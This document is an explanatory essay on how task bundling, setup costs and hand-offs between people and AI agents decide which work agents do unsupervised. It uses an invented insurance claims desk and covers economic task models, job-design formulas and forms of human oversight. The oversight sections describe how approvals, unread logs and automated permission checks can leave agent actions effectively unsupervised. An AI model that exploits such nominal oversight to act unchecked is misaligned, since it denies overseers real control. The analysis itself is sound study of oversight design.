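# How task bundling, setup costs and hand-offs decide which work AI agents do unsupervised

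## Steps, tasks, jobs and what counts as unsupervised

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing records. A chatbot without tools can only return text. This definition follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models. Firms now give agents a good deal of office work, but unevenly. A firm may let an agent do one step of a process with nobody watching and leave another step to a person, even though both are equally easy for the agent. Since difficulty cannot explain the difference, the explanation must lie in the work on either side of each step, the job the step belongs to, and the cost of having someone check it.

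In an invented example, an insurer's claims desk handles every claim in five steps: recording the claim, collecting the documents, deciding whether the policy covers the loss, calculating the payment and writing to the claimant. An agent is equally good at recording claims and calculating payments, since both mean putting figures in the right places under fixed rules, but it does only the first unsupervised. It records the claim and goes straight on to collect the documents. The adjuster, the employee who settles claims, first looks when the file is complete, and she does not go back to the record. She then decides on coverage and calculates the payment herself, because she already has the policy open and would spend longer briefing the agent and checking its sum. The agent drafts the letter, and she reads it before it goes out.

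### Production as a set of tasks

Economists usually study automation by dividing production into tasks and asking who or what can do each one most cheaply. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) illustrates this with a smartphone. Its production includes designing the phone, making the chip and battery, assembling the parts, checking quality and marketing. The maker can use craft workers, less skilled workers, robots or people with computerised equipment for the assembly. The paper traces the approach to a 1998 growth model by Zeira. Autor and colleagues first used it to study inequality systematically in 2003. They argued that computers replace people in routine work because they can cheaply follow any step-by-step instructions that a person can write down.

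With its productivity terms gathered together, the rule for assigning a task x is short:

p(x) = the smallest of 1/m(x), w₁/n₁(x), w₂/n₂(x), and so on

Here p(x) is the cost of one unit of the task, and m(x) is the amount of the task that one unit of machinery or software produces, at a price set to 1. Each w is the wage of one group of workers, and each n(x) is the amount a worker in that group produces. The task goes to the machine or group of workers with the lowest cost per unit. Where no machine can do the task, m(x) is zero and only workers are compared. Automation means that m(x) jumps from zero to a level at which the machine does the task for less than the cheapest workers. If a clerk at the claims desk earns $30 an hour and records ten claims an hour, recording costs $3 a claim, and the agent takes over once it can record a claim for less than that. A separate comparison of the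 same kind determines who calculates the payments.

The approach has worked well on the questions it was built for. Acemoglu and colleagues applied it to 500 groups of American workers and found that automation and new tasks together account for 67% to 84% of the change in wage differences between the groups from 1980 to 2016. The order in which a phone factory does its work hardly matters in a study of wages across a whole economy.

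The order of steps and their grouping into jobs matter a great deal for deciding which steps an agent does alone. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, object that task models leave out both. In their model, a firm may give a step to AI in one workflow and keep the identical step manual in another, depending on how reliably AI does the neighbouring steps. The rule above cannot produce that result, because it always assigns steps with identical costs the same way.

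Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that counting the tasks AI can do in an occupation is an incomplete guide to AI's effects on that occupation, because labour markets price jobs, not tasks. An insurer that wants someone to decide on coverage hires an adjuster and pays for the whole job. AI's effect on that job depends partly on how much it costs to separate one task from the rest.

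### Steps, tasks, jobs and seams

Demirer and colleagues call the smallest unit of work a *step*, which is what Acemoglu and colleagues mean by a task. For Demirer and colleagues, a *task* is one step, or several adjacent steps, that a worker handles as one piece of work. In their model, each task is a single step when there is no AI, but with agents a task can include several steps. The claims desk has five steps, but the adjuster has only four tasks. Her first task is to receive a finished file, which covers both the recording and the collecting. Her other three are deciding on coverage, calculating the payment and dealing with the letter.

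A *job* is the set of tasks that a firm assigns to one worker. Here one adjuster does all four. A larger insurer might have a clerk receive the files and leave the rest to the adjuster, which makes two jobs out of the same tasks. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) describes the boundary between jobs as a compromise, an idea that goes back to economists of the 1970s and 1990s. Narrow jobs let people specialise, but someone then has to combine their work, and each hand-off takes time and loses information.

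A *seam* is a point where work passes between a person and an agent, in either direction. The claims desk has three of them. The agent passes the file to the adjuster, the adjuster passes the payment figure to the agent, and the agent passes the draft letter back. When a clerk gives a file to an adjuster there is a hand-off but no seam, since both are people. (Demirer and colleagues also write of "natural seams", in another sense: places where the work has reached a self-contained state, such as a signed-off specification, that one worker can easily describe to the next.)

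### Three ways of doing a step

Demirer and colleagues call a step manual if a person does it by hand, augmented if an AI system does it and a person then reviews the output, and automated if an AI system does it and no one reviews the output. At the claims desk, the coverage decision and the calculation are manual, the document file and the letter are augmented, and recording the claim is automated.

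An automated step here takes no direct human time. The term is broader in the task models, where a machine automates a task by taking it over, whatever people do afterwards, and checking its work would count as a separate task. Demirer and colleagues treat checking as part of the step, so they can include it in the time the step takes. If prompting the AI and checking one attempt takes a worker time t, and the AI succeeds with probability q, repeating this until an attempt succeeds takes t/q on average. One of their example steps takes 8 units of time by hand and 4 per AI attempt, and the AI succeeds nine times in ten. With review it takes 4/0.9, or about 4.4 units, so AI is the better choice. Another takes 6 units by hand and 3.5 per attempt, but the AI succeeds only three times in ten. With review it would take about 11.7 units, so a firm considering this step alone would leave it with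 a person.

This arithmetic assumes that the worker recognises every failed attempt, though real reviewers miss some. It also assumes that a person always reviews an AI step that stands alone. A step can therefore go unreviewed only inside an AI chain, which is a run of adjacent AI steps where a person checks only the last output. Recording the claim is one of these unreviewed steps. Real firms do not have to review standalone steps, and the insurer could send the agent's letters without anyone reading them.

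How well an agent performs does not determine how much it does alone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, distinguishes capability, which is how well an agent does on tests, from autonomy, which is the degree to which it acts without the user's involvement. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats autonomy as a setting in the software around the agent that an operator can adjust for each task, tool and company policy. An operator can let an agent record claims unsupervised, for example, but require review of the letters it drafts.

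### Five forms of supervision

Review of the output is only one way for a person to supervise an agent. The forms differ mainly in when the person looks.

| Form | What the person does | At the claims desk |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Says yes or no before the agent acts | The adjuster confirms every request for a document before the agent sends it |
| Reviewing the output | Examines the finished result before anyone uses it | She reads the draft letter before it goes out |
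| Watching and interrupting | Follows the work as it happens and can break in | She sees the agent writing to the wrong hospital and stops it |
| Auditing afterwards | Examines some or all of the work after its use | A manager reads twenty closed claims a month |
| None | Nothing | The agent's record of the claim goes straight into its search for documents |

Approving each action gives a person the earliest chance to prevent harm, but it is also the first form of oversight to break down as the work grows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls approving every action impossible once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends human decisions at defined points that match the risk and reversibility of what the agent is about to do. Many systems already work this way. *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes agents that run freely until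 a trigger stops them, such as an action that touches sensitive data or a drop in the agent's confidence below a threshold. A person then sees only what sets off a trigger, and everything else proceeds under another form of oversight or none.

What the person sees also matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in carrying it out. An adjuster who agrees to "request the hospital records, then assemble the file" cannot tell from the plan whether the agent typed the right patient number. If the agent asks her only after it has done something irreversible, her answer cannot undo it, and the paper calls this notification.

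Several forms can apply to one piece of work at different levels. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask users by default to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the default on several subscription plans since August 2026 has been an automated check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. At Adobe and at the self-driving company Nuro, no person approves the individual actions, but engineers review the finished code changes. The automated check may well stop more harmful actions than a tired user would, but no person has examined the actions it lets through.

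A step is *unsupervised* if no person examines its output before someone or something uses it. Approval and output review make a step supervised, provided that the person actually looks. Watching makes a step supervised only if the watcher follows that step. An audit after the output has been used leaves the step unsupervised, though it may let the firm repair the damage.

### A log that nobody reads

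In a second version of the claims desk, the agent does all five steps and sends the letters itself. The software logs every action, and a manager can open the log whenever she likes but never has. She also has a button that stops the agent, and when the agent can't find a policy number, it asks her and she supplies it. Does this desk have a human in the loop?

In common usage, someone who answers the agent's questions is plausibly in the loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the human-in-the-loop approach as one in which people take an active part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes up a stricter distinction from Baum and Laux. On their account, a person is *in* the loop if the process cannot produce its output without her, and *on* the loop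 if she stands outside the process but can prevent, change or override its output. The manager is in the loop for every claim with a missing policy number, but this does not show whether the agent decided the claim correctly. Her stop button puts her on the loop, where Baum and Laux locate oversight proper, but she does not know what the agent is doing and so has no reason to press it.

In a third position, *over* the loop, a person sets the objectives and reviews overall performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that reviewers in this position notice harm to individuals late, and that they need a record of actions. The log provides that record, but nobody carries out the review.

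All five steps at this desk are unsupervised. Suppose a claimant's policy began on 15 March and her house flooded on 21 March, but the agent records the flood date as 12 March, before the policy began, and refuses a valid claim. The log shows the mistake, but no one checks it before the refusal letter goes out. If the manager began reading fifty logs every Friday, she might find the error and reverse the decision within a week. The step would still be unsupervised, because her review would come after the letter, but the insurer would have a way to correct the mistake.

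An approval step provides no real supervision if reviewers approve without checking, just as a log provides none if nobody reads it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that where approvals are pro forma, the agent's real autonomy is higher than the firm's policy states, and proposes looking at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code show why an approval rate alone is hard to interpret. Users approve 97% of requests for single actions, which may mean that they click without reading or that most of the actions are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve.

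The same ambiguity affects statistics. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls (single actions by an agent) made through its public programming interface appear to have a human in the loop in some way. Claude classified the calls individually, without seeing the customer's whole system. Calls by an agent like the manager's could be counted in the 73% because she answers its questions. Calls by an agent that writes letters could be left out, even though an adjuster reads every letter in another program.

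## Why splitting work between people is costly

An insurer with many claims could leave its adjusters to decide on coverage and hire a clerk, at a lower wage, to calculate the payments. But after each decision the adjuster would have to write down which losses the policy covers and which limits apply, and the clerk would have to read the note and ask about anything unclear. That extra time is a *coordination cost*, which arises only because more than one worker handles the claim. The *hand-off cost* is the part of the coordination cost that comes from passing work from one worker to the next, and it includes both time and lost information.

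Production cost is the cost of doing the work itself, here the minutes it takes to calculate a payment. Checking cost is the cost of finding out whether the result is right. To tell the three costs apart, imagine one person doing everything. She would still have to calculate the payment and might still check her figures, but she would have nobody to brief. One activity can serve two purposes. For example, a clerk who reads the adjuster's note to calculate the payment may also notice that the adjuster has misread the policy.

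*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) defines coordination, following a 1990 paper by Malone and Crowston, as managing how activities depend on each other. One activity may need another's output, as the coverage decision needs the complete file. Two activities may share a resource, such as a budget, or need to happen at related times, as when an inspector meets a claimant at a flooded house. The paper distinguishes coordination from cooperation, which concerns whether each worker has a reason to do their part. For example, drivers coordinate by agreeing on a side of the road and cooperate by staying on it when they could gain by overtaking.

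### From the size of a firm to the width of a job

Economists first used coordination costs to explain firms. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. The standard view of his time was that prices direct production by drawing workers to the jobs that pay better. Coase pointed out that this fails inside a firm, where a worker changes departments because someone orders him to.

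His answer was that using the market costs something. An insurer could buy every coverage decision from a freelance adjuster, but it would have to find out the going price and negotiate a contract each time. A long contract would save some of that effort. But the insurer can't say years ahead which claims it will want decided, so the contract could only describe the service in general terms and leave the details for later. An employment contract does this by having the worker agree to follow directions, within limits, for a certain pay.

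Organising work inside a firm has costs too, and Coase expected them to rise with the firm's size because managers would make more mistakes about where to use people and equipment. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm. He thought firms would reach this point sooner if their activities were far apart or dissimilar, or if prices were likely to change.

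The same reasoning applies one level down, to the jobs within a firm. Adam Smith had held that the size of the market is the main limit on how finely people divide their work, since a specialist needs enough customers. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argued that the cost of combining specialists is more often the limit. They put the trade-off in one line:

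y = B(H, n) − C(n)

Here n is the number of specialists in a team. They share the tasks equally, so a larger n means narrower jobs. B is what each member produces before coordination costs. It rises with H, the general knowledge available to the team, and with n, because people who concentrate on fewer tasks get better at them and have more reason to invest in the skill. C is the coordination cost per member, which also rises with n, and y is B minus C. The team is at its best size when one more specialist would add as much to C as to B.

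Suppose, for illustration, that B is 10 times the square root of n and C equals n. The best team then has 25 members, each with a net output of 50 − 25 = 25. In a town with only ten workers, the size of the market limits the team, and all ten join. In a city with a thousand workers, the best team has 25 members, and doubling the population doesn't change that. Halving the coordination cost raises the best team size to 100.

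Becker and Murphy give examples of how the need to coordinate limits specialisation. Most paediatricians in a city do not specialise in particular childhood diseases, even though the city has plenty of sick children. Parents often do not know what is wrong with a child, so they would have to visit several doctors if each were a narrow specialist. Specialists do exist for liver disease and cancer, which take a great deal of knowledge to detect and treat. Historians could each study only a few years, but they would then have to consult each other constantly about what came before and after, so they choose longer, more self-contained periods.

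These cases make it unlikely that market size is always what limits specialisation. They do not show how often coordination costs are the limit instead, because Becker and Murphy did not measure those costs. Becker and Murphy also say they have no systematic evidence for their prediction that workers in centrally planned economies specialised less. Their C includes misunderstandings between specialists, but also shirking, which gets more tempting as each member's share of the output shrinks, and attempts by one specialist to extract more pay from others who cannot finish without them. An AI system might reduce the misunderstandings but not the other two problems.

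### What a job costs

Demirer and colleagues turn the trade-off into a rule for designing jobs. In their model, each task requires a certain amount of skill and a certain amount of time. The cost of a job, per unit of output, is

(sum of the skill requirements of its tasks) × (sum of its task times + hand-off time)

The first bracketed term is the wage. A worker must have every skill the job demands, and the firm pays for all of them throughout the job, even when she uses only one. The paper's example is a professor who wipes the board at a professor's rate of pay. The university could hire someone cheaper to wipe it, but the professor would have to find that person mid-lecture and explain what to wipe, which would cost more than it saved.

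The second bracket is the time the firm pays for. Hand-off time occurs only where a job ends and the work passes to another worker, so the last job has none. Its length depends on where the firm splits the work. The task times already include briefing and checking any AI system, so a "hand-off" in this formula always means one between people.

Without hand-off time, the firm would give every task to a separate worker, because splitting a job never adds to the time and always reduces the skill that each worker must have. The paper's main example has three tasks. Task 1 needs a skill of 3 and takes 1 unit of time, with 3 more to hand the result over. Task 2 needs a skill of 1 and takes 2 units, with half a unit for the hand-off. Task 3 needs a skill of 2 and takes 2 units. The firm can group them in four ways:

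| Jobs | Cost if hand-offs are free | Cost with hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 separate | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 | 12 + 2.5 + 4 = 18.5 |
| 1 and 2 together, 3 separate | 12 + 4 = 16 | 14 + 4 = 18 |
| 1 separate, 2 and 3 together | 3 + 12 = 15 | 12 + 12 = 24 |
| All together | 30 | 30 |

If hand-offs took no time, full specialisation would be the cheapest arrangement, with a cost of 9. Counting the time they take, its cost more than doubles to 18.5, mostly because the most skilled worker spends three units of time handing off work that took her one unit to do. Joining tasks 1 and 2 removes that hand-off and lowers the total cost to 18. The firm keeps task 3 separate because the hand-off before it takes only half a unit of time.

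The model makes three simplifications that matter for real jobs. First, it assumes that different tasks require separate skills, so a worker who can do two tasks earns the sum of two wages. Real skills overlap, which makes broad jobs cheaper than the formula implies. Second, it counts only the time that the worker passing on the work spends on a hand-off, although the recipient spends time too. Third, it counts a bad hand-off only as lost time, so if the adjuster's note omits a policy limit and the clerk pays too much, the formula does not include the overpayment.

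### How AI moves the boundaries of jobs

With only two tasks, the formula gives a simple condition for joining them. Call their skills c₁ and c₂, their times t₁ and t₂, and the hand-off time between them h. Two separate jobs cost c₁(t₁ + h) + c₂t₂, and one combined job costs (c₁ + c₂)(t₁ + t₂). The combined job is cheaper if

c₁h > c₁t₂ + c₂t₁

The left side is the cost of the hand-off, and the right side is the cost of idle skill. When one person does both tasks, the firm pays for each skill even while that person is doing the task that needs only the other.

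Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour for knowing how to decide on coverage and $20 for knowing how to calculate payments, so someone who does both earns $60. Without AI, a decision takes 30 minutes, a calculation 18 and the hand-off 12. With AI's help, the decision takes 12 minutes and the calculation 3, including time to check the AI's work.

| | Two jobs | One job |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | $34 | $48 |
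| With AI, hand-off still 12 minutes | $17 | $15 |
| With AI, hand-off cut to 6 minutes | $13 | $15 |

When people do the work by hand, the insurer should employ a specialist and a clerk. If AI speeds up the work but not the hand-off, one adjuster should do both jobs, because the tasks are then so short that little skill goes unused. If AI also halves the hand-off time, two jobs are best again. With AI, splitting the work is better only if the hand-off takes less than 9 minutes.

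An AI system that speeds up the work and the hand-offs in equal proportion does not move job boundaries, because the costs of all job designs in the formula fall by the same factor and the designs keep the same ranking. Jobs get broader if the work speeds up more than the hand-offs, and narrower if the hand-offs speed up more.

Changes in the skill a task requires can also favour either splitting or combining tasks. Demirer and colleagues point out that if AI did task 1 in their three-task example and a person only verified the result, the hand-off would cost less because it would take up a less skilled worker's time. If the required skill fell from 3 to 1 and all times, including hand-offs, stayed the same, three separate jobs would cost 10.5, while joining tasks 1 and 2 would cost 11. Full specialisation would again be cheapest.

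For this reason Demirer and colleagues do not predict whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower. They also have not tested this half of their model. Their data on AI use cover work as firms currently arrange it, and they judge that too little time has passed for firms to reorganize jobs and for workers to retrain.

Job boundaries also affect how much an agent does unsupervised. In the model, an AI chain (adjacent AI steps with one check at the end) belongs to a single worker, so it cannot extend past the end of that worker's job. If an insurer has one person decide on coverage and another calculate the payment, someone looks at the work between the two steps. If the insurer merges the two jobs, AI can do both steps before anyone looks. Costly hand-offs therefore give firms a reason to create broad jobs, which make long unsupervised runs possible.

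### Whether AI makes hand-offs cheaper

Demirer and colleagues treat hand-off time as fixed in their calculations, but they think AI probably lowers it, for example by summarising what a worker did or drafting hand-off documents. Some direct evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors write notes whenever a patient leaves their care. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared notes that emergency physicians wrote for 50 cases with and without a language model. With the model, the median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds, and the notes were more complete and more correct.

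A year earlier, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported a less favourable result for the notes that emergency departments send to hospital wards. The study used 1,600 patient records. The model's notes scored 4.06 out of 5 for patient safety, against 4.50 for physicians' notes, though the evaluation found no critical risks. Models have improved a great deal since then, and in the later study the physicians used the model as an assistant. Together the results make it likely that AI can at least halve the time needed to write a hand-off note without making the note worse.

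After one worker writes a hand-off note, the next worker still has to read it and ask questions, often in a meeting. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports a randomised experiment with over 6,000 workers at 56 firms, some of whom got access to Microsoft's AI assistant for office software. Those with access used it most often to summarise meetings, but they did not spend correspondingly less time in them. Meeting time fell significantly at some firms and rose significantly at just as many others.

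*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), also about workers with access to Copilot, suggests why. People changed the habits they could change alone, such as spending less time on email while handling about as much of it. Time in recurring meetings, which nobody can shorten without colleagues, stayed the same. This pattern favours broader jobs, because individual work gets faster while coordination takes as long as before. But the first of these experiments took place during Copilot's early rollout, when Copilot was an assistant for individuals. Agents that pass work along by themselves could have a larger effect, and a firm that redesigned its meetings around the summaries might save time that no single worker could.

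Over a longer period, coordination costs may fall a long way and then stop. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models the share of a manager's time that each worker takes up as

c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γK)

Here c₀ is the share without AI, K is the amount of AI the firm uses for coordination, and γ is how effective that AI is. The floor f is the share taken up by decisions that still need a person because they have serious consequences and the firm cannot cheaply try out the alternatives. A manager can coordinate at most 1/c workers, so if each worker takes 10% of her time, she can manage ten. With a floor of 2%, she could never manage more than fifty, but if there were no floor, the number would grow without limit as the firm added AI.

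Farach assumes the floor on coordination costs rather than measuring it. He cites a study by Ewens and Giroud of more than 3,100 American public companies, which reduced their layers of management after adopting AI. That is consistent with falling coordination costs, but it doesn't show how far they will fall. He also warns against applying the formula directly to a person who supervises several agents, because nobody has tested whether each agent takes up a manager's time the way a worker does.

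Some economists expect much larger savings where agents work with each other. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) takes up Coase's question of what limits a firm's size and argues that the obstacles to growth seem to come from human limits, since agents can exchange information almost instantly. A few large firms might then operate across many industries. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), however, AI with average human abilities works best in firms of about seven copies. Making the AI more skilled at tasks lowers production costs, but the best firm size increases only if coordination improves.

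Agents have coordination problems too. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment in which several agents shared a budget for one project. The project lost more quality when an agent divided the money than when the agent only estimated what each task needed and a simple algorithm divided it. The gap widened as budgets got tighter and projects more complex. The agents predicted costs reasonably well but were worse at acting on their predictions.

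Better software can fix this problem, and the algorithm in the experiment already fixed part of it. But a person who takes over work from an agent still has to read and understand it, however quickly the agent writes the summary. If the cost of hand-offs between agents falls faster than the cost of hand-offs that involve people, firms will save the most by grouping the agents' steps together and involving people as rarely as possible.

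## Which jobs can be split so that an agent takes a part

Handing a task to an agent can cost a lot for one part of a job and almost nothing for another, and Garicano and colleagues build their theory on this difference. They call a job a *weak bundle* if its tasks can be separated at low cost. In a *strong bundle*, separating them costs so much that they stay with one worker, even if a machine could do some of them.

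### Assisting a worker or taking over a task

Garicano and colleagues model a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. The AI can assist, so that a person still does the whole job and uses AI for part of it, or it can do its task autonomously and leave the other to the person. The choice depends on the cost of separation. In a simplified version, a firm takes the task out of the job if

m + s < wt

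Here m is what the agent costs, s is the cost of separating the task, w is the worker's pay per minute, and t is the number of minutes she needs for the task with AI's help. Suppose an adjuster earns $1 a minute and calculates a payment in 3 minutes with AI's help, while an agent could do it alone for 20 cents. If she needed 5 minutes to write out her coverage decision for the agent, the split would cost $5.20, compared with $3 for doing the calculation herself, and it would not be worth it even if the agent were free. If the agent could read the decision from a form that she fills in anyway, the split would cost 20 cents.

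Better AI can reduce s as well as m, for example by working out the adjuster's decision from her notes. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026) summarises a talk in which Garicano described an autonomy threshold, the level of ability at which AI can complete a task alone. Below the threshold AI helps a worker, as cruise control helps a driver, and above it AI replaces the worker. The threshold is higher for messier work, so the same model may cross it in one job but not in another.

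A worker in a strong bundle still sells the complete service and keeps the larger share of the revenue, as Garicano explains in *The task is not the job*, an essay on Silicon Continent. In a weak bundle, she sells only the tasks the machine does not do. Whether firms then need fewer workers depends on demand. If a claim takes an adjuster 60 minutes and an agent takes over 20 of them, the same number of claims requires a third fewer adjuster hours. Claims would have to rise by half to keep every adjuster busy, but cutting an insurer's costs does not cause more floods. In a strong bundle, an assistant that saves the adjuster 20 minutes per claim also reduces the hours needed, even though she still handles the whole claim.

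When software takes over one task in a job, the effect on pay depends on which task it is. Gans describes work by Autor and Thompson on this in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is more demanding and fewer people qualify for it, so wages can rise while employment falls. Wages can fall and employment can rise if software instead takes over the most expert task, because more people can do the rest.

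Splitting a job also affects supervision. An adjuster who uses AI in her own job is likely to see its output, because she needs it for her next task. Once a task leaves her job, the insurer has to pay someone to check the output or use it unchecked. Weak bundles therefore make unsupervised work easier to arrange.

### Context, learning and responsibility

Garicano gives three reasons why splitting a job can be expensive. The first is that a firm often cannot tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. A customer may report a small bug and turn out to have a serious problem with the account. Whoever takes over then needs to know what the customer has said and what the first worker has tried. Wu spent time at a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years. A senior manager there told him that separating the routine tasks from the delicate ones would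 mean switching too often between AI and people.

Unpredictable work is not always safe from automation. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* reports Garicano's example of a receptionist. Every visitor wants something different, but a kiosk may replace her because most of the questions are easy.

Tasks also stay together because doing one helps with another. In Garicano's example, a radiologist reads a scan better after speaking with the patient and reviewing the clinical record. Strictly, this is context again, because the information concerns one patient. Learning in the usual sense carries over to later patients. For example, a radiologist who reads many ordinary scans may become better at reading unusual ones. The distinction matters because a good written record can pass on context but cannot replace practice.

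The last reason is responsibility. The economists Alchian and Demsetz pointed out that when several workers contribute to one result, it is hard to tell whose part went wrong. Clients and regulators want one person to answer for the whole. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents. It classes document extraction as easy to verify and easy to transfer responsibility for, so a firm can buy it as a separate component. It classes final approval as hard on both counts. These classifications illustrate a theory and do not come from measurements.

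Radiology is the usual example of a strong bundle. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists. A year later researchers released CheXNet, a model that detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Yet American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, according to Mousa's article, quoted in A Learning Day's *AI isn’t replacing radiologists* (2025). Average pay has since reached $571,000, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). Garicano's explanation is that radiologists also talk to patients, advise surgeons, decide hard cases and sign the diagnosis.

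Of these, contact with patients is the least convincing explanation. Many radiologists already read scans remotely for patients they never meet, so hospitals can separate reading scans from talking to patients. The signature is more convincing, because a remote radiologist is still responsible for the diagnosis. But a legislature could remove the legal requirement for a signature. Rising demand for scans could also explain the record hiring, even if AI did part of the work. The figures show that machines' skill at reading scans did not make radiologists redundant, but they don't establish why.

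Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist whom Willison (2025) quotes, goes further and suggests that the idea of jobs as bundles of tasks may be incomplete. He knows of no task at which radiologists beat AI, and he suspects that people find the idea plausible mainly for jobs they do not know well. Garicano and colleagues can reply that a strong bundle needs only a high cost of separation, even if people are not better than AI at any of the tasks. That reply is convincing only if someone measures the cost of separation directly, because it would be circular to call radiology a strong bundle on the grounds that radiologists kept their jobs.

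Travel agents had a much weaker bundle. A traveller can state her dates and destination in a short form and check the ticket herself, and issuing tickets probably teaches a travel agent little about planning a trip. After booking moved online, employment fell more than 60% from its dot-com-era peak. The travel agents who stayed moved into planning expensive trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025, though part of that rise may have come from lower-paid agents leaving. The occupation evidently contained some tasks that were easy to separate and others that were not, so labelling a whole occupation as weakly or strongly bundled can mislead.

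### Three rival explanations

In *Workflows and Automation*, Trammell (2026) links tasks only through learning, meaning that doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. He calls a group of tasks that are strongly linked in this way a workflow. Automating the first few tasks of a workflow changes output little or not at all, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the tasks that machines cannot do. Once machines can do every task, nobody needs the practice and the firm can automate the whole workflow. Output rises further if the machines also learn from experience and can do more tasks than any one person.

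Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes an example in which a programmer spends four hours writing code and four hours debugging it. An AI system that writes all the code saves her four hours only if debugging still takes four. If she debugs unfamiliar code at half her usual speed, debugging takes eight hours and she saves no time. An AI system that could also do the debugging would save her all eight hours.

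Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, looks instead at the worker who receives half-finished work and has to work out what was done before. In his model, the most expert task in a job sets the wage. An adjuster who could earn $40 an hour for coverage decisions alone therefore also costs $40 an hour while she calculates payments. An 18-minute calculation costs $12 if she does it and $6 if a clerk at $20 an hour does it. Splitting the job is therefore cheaper as long as the clerk needs less than 18 more minutes to work out what the adjuster decided.

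In this model, automation splits a job if the machine accepts and returns work in a fixed format (a standardised interface). Nobody then has to reconstruct anything, so the tasks before and after the machine no longer need the same person. If operating the machine requires the worker's own knowledge of the case, some jobs below the most expert one can instead get broader, at least while the number of different jobs stays the same. As in the job-cost formula, cheaper hand-offs can also move the boundaries between jobs without any automation.

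Gans expects standardised interfaces to cause sudden reorganisations. Gradual improvements in technology also shift the best boundary between jobs, but a firm saves little by following each shift, because small adjustments near the best boundary hardly change costs. He also finds that a strong bundle may protect only the expert. If the adjuster takes over the clerk's calculations with a machine's help, her job survives and the clerk's disappears.

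A firm that has automated a task still has to decide how to group the remaining tasks. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a hospital where AI begins to read medical images. The hospital could have one clinician both consult with patients and monitor the AI model, or hire a separate specialist for the monitoring. The clinician would also see the patients' cases, while the specialist may know more about the model but less about any particular patient.

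*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models the quality of a result as the product of the quality of every task, so poor work on one task spoils good work on the others. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, she spends the freed time on the tasks she keeps. Gans calls this the focus mechanism in *The Last Ten Per Cent*.

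Suppose an insurance adjuster has an hour for each claim and gets 80% of coverage decisions and 90% of payments right. If the errors are independent, she gets both right in 72% of claims. Suppose an agent then takes over the payments and gets only 85% right, but the adjuster spends the whole hour on coverage and gets 95% of those decisions right. Both are now right in about 81% of claims, even though the agent calculates payments less accurately than she did. If her coverage decisions had stayed at 80%, both would be right in only 68% of claims, and even a perfect agent could not raise that above 80%.

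Automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so firms may go a long time without change and then adopt several tools at once. Partial automation can also raise workers' income, because it makes the tasks they still do more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb therefore expect that just adding up the tasks AI could do will overstate job losses.

### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations overlap in ordinary cases, but they give different answers when an agent masters one task and nothing else.

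| Explanation | Which tasks leave the job | If an agent masters payment calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Garicano and colleagues | Those that are cheap to separate | It leaves if briefing the agent costs less than doing the sum |
| Trammell | Whole groups of related tasks, late and together | The adjuster keeps doing some calculations for practice |
| Gans | Those with a standardised interface | It leaves once a form carries her decision to the agent |
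| Gans and Goldfarb | Those that take time from the remaining human work | It leaves, even if the agent is slightly worse than she is |

The sharpest disagreement is over whether an adjuster makes better or worse coverage decisions when she stops calculating payments. Trammell expects worse decisions because she gets less practice, while Gans and Goldfarb expect better ones because she has more time. A field experiment with supermarket cashiers supports the idea that people do a task better when they can focus on it. Cashiers normally scan the goods and take the payment, and those who scanned faster took longer over the payment. *Automation Enables Specialization* reports that cashiers scanned over 10% faster when they only scanned, and that learning did not explain the gain. But the experiment measured speed in simple work, where practice at taking payments can hardly affect scanning.

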